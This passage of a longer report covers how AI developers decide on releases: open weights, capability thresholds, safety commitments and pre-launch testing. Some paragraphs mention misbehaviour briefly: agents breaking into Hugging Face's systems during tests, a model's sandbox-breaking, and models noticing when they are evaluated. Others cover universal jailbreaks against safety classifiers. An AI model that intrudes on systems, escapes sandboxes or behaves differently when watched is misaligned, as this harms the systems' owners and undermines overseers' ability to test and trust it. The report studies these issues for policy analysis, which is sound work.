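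A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability from the model before publishing it. OpenAI filtered some material on chemical and biological hazards out of the training data for gpt-oss. The Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with weakened abilities for cyberattacks, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno in *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Removing an ability should hold up better than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to train the missing ability into the model rather than get it to use one it already has. Weakening a model's cyberattack abilities may also make it less useful to people who defend computer systems, since they need many of the same skills.

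### Meta's path from a research licence to closed models

Meta responded to the LLaMA leak by releasing its next model more openly. In July 2023 it published Llama 2 for research and most commercial purposes, with a list of prohibited uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission. Meta held back the 34-billion-parameter model, one of four sizes, because it had not had time to test it thoroughly for harmful behaviour. It never released that model, although it had published a larger one with 70 billion parameters.

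A year later, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would be safer because more people could examine them and large institutions running powerful models could keep smaller bad actors in check. His commercial reasons were that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed system and did not rely on selling access to models for revenue.

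Meta limited this policy in February 2025. Its *Frontier AI Framework* said the company would not release a model it rated as high-risk until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing any it rated as critical-risk. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published openly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark without its weights, and in August it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer.

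Meta may have changed its policy out of caution or for commercial reasons, and the dates fit both explanations. Developers had received Llama 4 poorly in 2025, and Meta was spending heavily on a new research group whose results would have gone to competitors under the old policy. The change could apply only to new models, because people can keep using every Llama model they have downloaded, including the leaked LLaMA weights.

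### When DeepSeek would withhold weights

DeepSeek, which built its reputation on freely downloadable models, published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. The company said it remained committed to open weights but set out conditions under which it would not publish them. In a passage quoted in Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026), it said that the question is rarely whether to release a model, and more often through which channel and on what conditions. DeepSeek assesses downloads separately from its website and API, so it could approve a model for its own servers and never publish the weights.

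DeepSeek's policy covers four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving people on a large scale, or influencing people who make important decisions. DeepSeek gives each model a separate level in each area. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the level depends on how the model compares with others in that area, not on an overall ranking. A model that is mediocre overall could therefore face the strictest rules because it is unusually good at hacking.

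| Level | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the best open-weight model | The applicable safety assessments |
| L2 | At least equal to the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | An analysis against the company's red lines, strict measures to reduce risk, and approval by a committee |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | The same analysis and approval, with documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

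If a model is intended for download, DeepSeek must test it at every level without the safeguards that protect its hosted service. At L2 it must also consider releasing the model in stages, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

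DeepSeek's five red lines, spread across the four areas, mark the risks it will not accept. Each takes into account where the model would run, who might cause the harm and which abilities would make it possible. DeepSeek drew on a framework by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网, *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源*, 2026). Actualno quotes DeepSeek as saying that the lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. The required margin from those lines is also a matter of judgement.

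DeepSeek's ethics committee makes that judgement. The business news outlet Yicai reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs (刘, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). They come from the company's management and its security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, so some of them have an interest in the release. The committee can invite outside experts when it sees a need. DeepSeek has to record the safety margin only internally, so outsiders cannot check it unless the company publishes the record.

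DeepSeek considers whether a model is inclined to do harm as well as whether it can. 刘 gives the example of a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to. The lack of a harmful tendency offers some reassurance about a hosted model but much less about one with open weights, because users can train it to behave differently.

The levels also depend on what other companies publish. If DeepSeek has a model at L2 for cyberattacks and a competitor releases the weights of a stronger one, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the red-line analysis, although it is as dangerous as before. One argument for this is that withholding the weaker model would now protect few people. But if the competitor has been reckless, DeepSeek could publish something nearly as dangerous after only its ordinary checks. OpenAI had a similar problem when it compared each version of GPT-2 with the one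 before, but here another company can lower the standard.

The policy would still require more of Chinese developers than they have provided with most of their releases. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies. It is unclear whether DeepSeek's policy is in force. On 4 December, the day after DeepSeek published it, 观察者网 noticed that it had disappeared from the company's website.

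## Capability thresholds that promise safeguards before release

Under DeepSeek's policy, whether the company publishes a model's weights depends on how dangerous the model is. American developers have made similar promises about releases of every kind since 2023. In these if-then commitments, a developer promises to put certain safeguards in place before releasing a model that has a certain dangerous ability. Such a commitment could supply the exit criterion that OpenAI never set for GPT-2, provided that the developer can't easily reinterpret or rewrite the condition.

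Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September of that year. The company modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories follow when handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to contribute much to a catastrophe. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

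Anthropic promised two sets of safeguards for each level. It would have security measures to protect the weights from theft before it trained a model of that level, and measures against misuse before anyone used the model. If it fell behind on either, it would pause training or delay the release. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause or delay.

### From a test result to a release decision

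The first step is to test the model often enough to notice a dangerous ability before it is fully developed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test every three months and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. The tests were supposed to give a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the warning should come at 100. In the worst case, Anthropic tests the model at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again at 396, which is well past the warning point but still a third below the danger point.

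This arithmetic works only if the developer can measure the margin. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin, and that its methods could not predict such margins with confidence. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and omitted some basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The omission matters more than the delay because a model that underperforms in a test looks safer than it is. Anthropic judged the risk to be minimal. It dropped the numerical margin and extended the interval between tests to six months, arguing that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests.

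The developer then compares the results with a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force when Claude Opus 4 came out, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. No test measures this directly, so Anthropic tried to estimate how much more such people could do in a year with the model than with the online resources of 2023. It had to decide which tasks could stand in for making and using these weapons, and how much help counted as significant.

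From 2024, Anthropic dealt with some of this uncertainty by requiring itself to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Under this rule, an inconclusive test leads to more safeguards, whereas a developer that waits for proof of danger could release the model without them.

Next, the developer applies the safeguards and checks that they work. Anthropic required tests showing that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get consistent, dangerous help from the public version. It did not set a number of hours or a pass mark for these tests, because the right standard would also depend on how quickly it could detect and repair a failure. It noted that a model might be unable to pass if the company released the weights, so the policy left little room for open weights above the threshold.

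Anthropic gave the decision on whether to release a model to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share their decision with the board before a release, but did not need its approval. If the safeguards were not ready, they could approve temporary ones that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. If those were not enough either, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete the weights, though it expected to do this rarely.

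### The first ASL-3 release

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model had crossed the capability threshold that required them, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to biological weapons, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that it behaved differently from any model they had tried before. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 had improved less, and Anthropic released it under ASL-2.

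Anthropic called the ASL-3 safeguards a precaution, but its policy left it little choice. The company had promised to treat a model as dangerous unless it could show otherwise, so when the test results became ambiguous, it had to add the safeguards, keep testing or hold the model back. It could add the safeguards at once because it had begun preparing them months earlier, when the previous model showed some improvement on the same tests. This preparation is good evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did.

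The main safeguard was a set of real-time classifiers. To train them, Anthropic defined categories of prohibited, sensitive but permissible, and plainly harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, ways of writing requests that reliably get around a model's safeguards. Its experts had advised that building a biological weapon takes a long time and many difficult steps, so an attacker would need repeated help rather than a single fact such as the formula for sarin.

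Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower checks of past conversations, rewards for people who reported jailbreaks, and a plan to fix weaknesses within days or weeks. It exempted vetted users from some blocks when their legitimate work required it. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it had identified remedies. It reserved the right to return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests showed the model had not crossed the threshold.

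Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded every "sophisticated" insider, so the standard no longer covered the employees best placed to steal the model. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access.

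Anthropic described this as a minor revision. It argued that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights. But a single employee who put the weights online would give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, much as happened with LLaMA. Anthropic cited no new evidence about insiders, and it is unclear whether the company could have met the broader standard by the launch date.

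Anthropic had also dropped a promise about the next level. In 2023, it committed to writing the tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would not still be devising the rules when it had a model that might break them. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company had released Opus 4 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic later told Lovely that its current policy did define which capabilities would call for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered the tests that would give warning of those capabilities.

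The word "quietly" is only partly accurate. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in the change log at the end of the policy that it had decided not to keep the commitment, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. But on its public page of updates, Anthropic mentioned only the replacement, a promise to reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

### The pledge to pause and its removal

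Anthropic called its pledge to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its scaling policy in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's work on the subject. It removed the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

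| Subject | Earlier commitment | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | 2023: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
| Competitors' behaviour | 2023: if other models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" | On the recommendations for the industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
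| Security for a model that greatly speeds up AI research | 2025: at minimum, protection against theft by states | Research projects on stronger security, with protection against states as a recommendation for the industry |

Anthropic says it would delay in two scenarios, both involving what it calls highly capable models. Such models could compress two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace of 2018 to 2024. In the first scenario, Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would delay until it had a strong argument that the risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Anthropic would then delay until its own precautions were at least as good.

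Neither scenario covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. If Anthropic and two rivals all had highly capable models and one rival had weak safeguards, the policy would not require Anthropic to delay. Commercial pressure to release would probably also be strongest in such a race. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which a company can do without any policy.

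Other duties remained or expanded, and Anthropic must now explain its decisions more fully than earlier versions of the policy required. Whatever its rivals do, it still plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It must publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its models with riskier ones elsewhere, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that helps oversee the company. For highly capable models, an outside expert must review any heavily redacted report and be free to publish criticism.

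Anthropic (2026) wrote that it removed the pledge partly because its thresholds had turned out to be more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a real laboratory but found those results ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, because the developer must decide whether the condition has been met before it has enough evidence to tell.

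Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models crossed the thresholds, but American policy had moved towards competition and economic growth. It doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considers protection against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

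Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of these weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. None covers hacking, so the policy did not require Anthropic to withhold Claude Mythos Preview six weeks later. In 2025, Anthropic had listed hacking as an ability that needed further study and had said it would consider "phased deployments" for models that were good at it. Anthropic never made phased deployment a requirement for such models, but it chose to use one for Mythos Preview.

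Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its existing threshold for automated AI research, but said it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

### OpenAI's framework and the clause about rivals

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place, and would keep developing it only if it rated high or lower.

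In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two thresholds and stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a "High" model, which could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier. It must have safeguards even while developing a "Critical" model, which could create new ways of causing severe harm. The thresholds now apply to what a model could do without safeguards, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards are sufficient.

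The same revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

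These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards in secret, but OpenAI still judges both the competitor's system and the effect of its own change. If the competitor had almost no safeguards, OpenAI would need few to stay ahead. Anthropic had reserved a similar right by May 2025. In a footnote to version 2.2, it wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent ones, because it would then add little to the risk. In that case, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. DeepSeek's levels can have the same effect.

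OpenAI first treated a product as "High" in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for the user. The rating was for biological and chemical risks. As with Opus 4, the company had no definitive proof that the system had crossed the threshold, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, it gave GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, its first "High" rating for hacking. On 1 September 2026, it gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for hacking, and it began releasing the model to selected customers two days later.

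None of these ratings barred release, and OpenAI had not promised that they would. They require the company to show that its safeguards are sufficient, so whether the framework worked depends on the quality of those safeguards, which OpenAI also judges.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's computer systems during internal tests in July 2026. CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models* reports that the company set out new security guidelines on 18 November, strengthened its monitoring and added security criteria for developing future models. OpenAI had reason to apply safeguards during development as well as at release, because the agents had caused harm before any customer had access to them.

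Google DeepMind and xAI attach different consequences to a threshold. Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, Google DeepMind cannot make a model generally available after it reaches a "critical capability level" until a company governance body accepts a written case that the risk is under control. The company therefore judges its own case for release. xAI's framework of August 2025 requires the finished system to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. A very capable model can pass if it refuses reliably enough, so capability alone does not block release. Outsiders can check this number more easily than a written case, but it shows little about what an attacker could get from the model with a good jailbreak.

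### Whether a developer can rewrite its own promise

Developers argue that safety rules have to follow the evidence, and some of their amendments support this. In 2023, Anthropic made early signs of self-replication an automatic trigger for ASL-3. A year later, it concluded that the abilities it had first described did not justify such strict safeguards, and replaced the trigger with a requirement for further tests. It had also learned that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. A company that could not revise its original rules would spend a lot of effort on poor measurements.

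Lovely accepts that new information can justify a change, but wants companies to distinguish between clarifying a detail and abandoning a commitment. By that standard, the change to the self-replication trigger is easily defensible, because Anthropic had revised its view of the danger. Removing the pause pledge is harder to defend. The ambiguity of the biological tests was new information, but under Anthropic's own rule, inconclusive results were a reason for caution. The other reasons concerned how burdensome or difficult the promise would be to keep.

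Anthropic had anticipated competition in 2023, when it considered what to do if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk. It decided that this would not excuse loosening its own restrictions, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed for a substantial loosening only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that would soon cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By 2026, it was treating ordinary competition as a sufficient reason to loosen its restrictions.

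Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. This could well be true, but any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody pauses. Anthropic recognises this as a collective action problem and wants outside bodies to judge the safety of every leading developer, preferably under law.

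The argument is also stronger for training than for release. A company that stops training may fall behind in research, but a company that delays a release can keep studying the model it has. It loses revenue, which funds research, and perhaps influence, but the loss is smaller and easier to reverse. The 2023 pledge covered both kinds of delay, and Anthropic later dropped both for some scenarios. Yet within weeks it withheld Mythos Preview. It was evidently able to delay a release in a competitive market, which weakens the case for dropping its promise to do so when safeguards are not ready.

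Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The latter view goes too far, because Anthropic built and applied the ASL-3 safeguards when its policy called for them, even though it was unsure they were necessary. But Anthropic said it could meet that commitment at a reasonable cost, and it withdrew the more demanding one before it had to keep it. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a pause would leave the field to less careful developers, had "not yet arisen". Its defenders can say that it was honest to change the policy early instead of breaking it later, while critics can say that the early change leaves no way to know whether Anthropic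 would have kept the pledge.

Anthropic denies that it can change the policy whenever it likes. Its spokesperson told Lovely that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and that the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This procedure makes a careless or secret change less likely, but the company can still change a rule shortly before it would apply. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish an amendment before it took effect but set no minimum notice period. Version 3.0 allows it to publish an amendment the day it takes effect.

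## Testing time and published evidence before launch

A promise to add safeguards once a model crosses a threshold depends on tests that can show whether the model has crossed it. The developer needs the results before it decides whether to release a model, and the results have to apply to the model it is about to release. Good tests take time, and OpenAI allowed less time for them as competition grew.

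### What a useful test requires

Developers often keep improving a model until shortly before launch, so testers may get a weaker version than the public does. This happened with GPT-4. OpenAI asked the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The center found that the versions it tried were ineffective at this, but OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 system card that the center never had the final version. That version could handle longer texts and solve problems better, which might have helped it succeed where the earlier ones failed.

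Testers also have to get the model to show what it can do. A model may fail at a dangerous task because it refuses, it lacks a tool or the tester phrased the request badly, and a determined attacker might overcome all three problems. Developers can therefore test a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Anthropic used one for some of its catastrophic-risk tests of Claude Mythos Preview and ran most of its other tests on the final version with safeguards.

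Finding the tools and instructions that help a model perform its best takes longer than running a fixed list of questions. METR, a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center's testing team, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with simple tools. It expected that more effort would have produced higher scores.

Developers also need test results early enough to act on them. A developer that learns of a problem the day before an announced launch must either accept an embarrassing delay or rush a fix, and will be tempted to decide the problem is small.

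### From months to days at OpenAI

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and announced it on 14 March 2023. The company wrote that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*, which summarises a later Financial Times report, says testers had up to six months and discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two, so a one-month test would probably have missed them. Microsoft had been running an early version of the model in its Bing search engine for five weeks before the announcement, so some members of the public already had access to it.

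GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post, in a report republished by the Sun Journal, said that OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the framework's tests began, and that testers had to fit those tests into a single week despite complaints from employees. One person told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process."

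OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. It had also held back some of the model's multimedia features for further safety work. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough for the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. The team had rehearsed for weeks. In April, it had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would instead launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

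Under the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which model OpenAI released, but not the release date, which is still better than the story of the party suggests. But the plan depended on someone recognising a bad result, and the team had warned the company's safety advisers that they would have little time to study the findings. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to examine its newest models. Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025) attributes this account to eight people, including employees and outside testers. Some researchers also said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as biological weapons, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. OpenAI did report biological tests when it released o3 that month, so the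 dispute was about how thorough the tests were.

OpenAI replied that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. It also told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were basically identical to those it released. Automation can reasonably shorten testing for known risks, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight and compare its answers with those of the previous model. It helps much less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for. A critical commentary, *OpenAI 13 Altman at TED and OpenAI Cutting Corners on Safety*, argues that people need time to think, probe the model and build tools before they can see what it does, and that they cannot do this in a few days.

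A developer that allows more time for testing may lose customers to one that allows less. Adler (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a minimum testing period for the most advanced models so that careful companies would not fall behind.

### Late and missing reports in 2025

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the White House they would publish reports, including safety test results, on significant new models more powerful than any already available. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a larger group that included xAI promised to be open about how they were assessing and managing severe risks. Neither promise set a deadline for publishing a system card. OpenAI published its card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the launch, and several more reports were late or missing the next year.

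| Product | Launch in 2025 | First system or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | Mid-April | About three weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | Six weeks |

OpenAI first offered deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, to subscribers on its most expensive plan without publishing a system card. The tool ran on an early version of o3, a stronger model than any OpenAI had released. Critics saw the missing card as a breach of the White House commitment. OpenAI published the card when it extended the tool to a cheaper plan, and said it had also run safety tests before the first launch.

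OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get a system card because it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced available). The White House commitment did exempt models that were not frontier models, but OpenAI itself decided which models those were, and GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o. A month later, OpenAI published some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page.

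Google said it had not yet published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the first release was experimental, and that it would publish one when the model became generally available. Within days of the launch, however, Google let people use the model free of charge. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. If a company can label a public release experimental, it can postpone the report until long after the risk has begun.

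Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, and critics cited xAI's Seoul commitments. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. That may well be true, since a late report does not mean the tests were late. But for six weeks, customers were using the model while nobody outside the company could check the results.

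Developers published more promptly in 2026. Anthropic's system cards for Mythos Preview, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have the same dates as the models' releases. OpenAI published a card even for an update to existing models. That card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections on topics including jailbreaks, health and obeying restrictions.

### What outside testers could do in 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, before its restricted release in April. These groups tested it for risks related to hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of human control, and Anthropic included their results in its overall assessment.

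The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Fable 5 before its public release in June. On launch day, Anthropic disclosed that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak "within a brief initial testing window". Anthropic did not say how long the window was or how close the institute had come. An outside programme that rewarded people for finding flaws had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, and other outside testers had found none that worked on long tasks.

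A thousand hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak is weaker evidence than it may seem. If equally skilled testers find them at a steady average rate of one every 333 hours, there is still a 5% chance that they find none in 1,000 hours. At that rate, attackers who together spent 10,000 hours would find about 30. The institute's quick progress also suggests that testers' skill may matter more than their hours.

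Anthropic released Fable 5 anyway, arguing that it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak. It aimed to make them so slow and expensive to find that it could detect attackers before they did widespread damage. That standard is defensible, but the institute had only begun its work, so Anthropic decided without knowing how much longer a skilled team would have needed.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model with two sets of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists three outside testers: the UK institute, METR and Frontier Design. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training the version METR knew as Model 3 in August or September. It released both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, which left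 between about six weeks and a little over three months for all the remaining work, including tests.

METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, as Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Testing a stronger version is the safer mistake for judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, but it provides less evidence about how the released model behaves. METR's findings also relied partly on results that Anthropic reported to it, and Mowshowitz suspects that METR could run few tests of its own.

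Models increasingly recognise tests, a newer problem that more time may not solve. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports a similar increase in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

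The public often learns of outside testers' findings from the developer. In its summary of the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that METR's tests were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Three weeks later, in its summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic described outside tests in much the same way without naming the tester. Readers learn little from such summaries about what the testers tried. Developers do sometimes include unwelcome findings. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra has a section on misaligned behaviour that the UK institute discovered.

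METR had far more time to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Over 11 weeks between August and October 2026, its team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The study examined the company and was not a test that a particular model had to pass before release.

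Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published study, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

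METR also reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic published in August, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It published the review on 5 November, after Anthropic had released both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic may have known METR's opinion earlier, but the public learned of the disagreement too late to raise it before either launch.

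### Why a system card cannot show that the tests mattered

A system card published at launch informs users, but it cannot show that a worse result would have changed the decision to launch, because readers learn the results and the decision at the same time. A developer that was ready to cancel the launch could publish the same card as one that had settled on the date months before. Developers also usually write cards for models they release, so readers rarely see one for a model that failed.

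A system card is more persuasive when it connects a specific finding to a specific change. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and decided to restrict the model because of the hacking skills it found in tests. It was the first time Anthropic had published a system card without making the model generally available. OpenAI reported a smaller change: it adjusted which high-risk requests GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol refuse after noticing that they had become easier to jailbreak, although Mowshowitz says this only partly solved the problem. Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account by trying jailbreaks on the released models, but they have to rely on Anthropic's account of how it reached its decision.

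Outside evidence can also show how much a decision depended on judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research applies to AI that doubles the pace of the company's progress. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic estimated that progress was 1.88 times as fast as before, with a likely range of 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Four days earlier, METR had published a similar estimate, 1.9. METR tentatively attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which supports Anthropic's conclusion, but the uncertainty was large. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic would have had to treat a result this uncertain as crossing the threshold.

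The day after the launch, Anthropic announced in an update to its stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Mowshowitz objects that the threshold applies to acceleration that Anthropic observes or expects, so the company should have counted it as met for Mythos 5.2. The update can be reconciled with Anthropic's earlier statement, but it might have complicated the launch if Anthropic had published it beforehand.

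OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outsiders get access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back to allow more time to meet its safety standards. Outsiders could judge these reviews much better if OpenAI announced the pass conditions before testing began and let the testers publish their results before launch.

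## Giving vetted defenders access first

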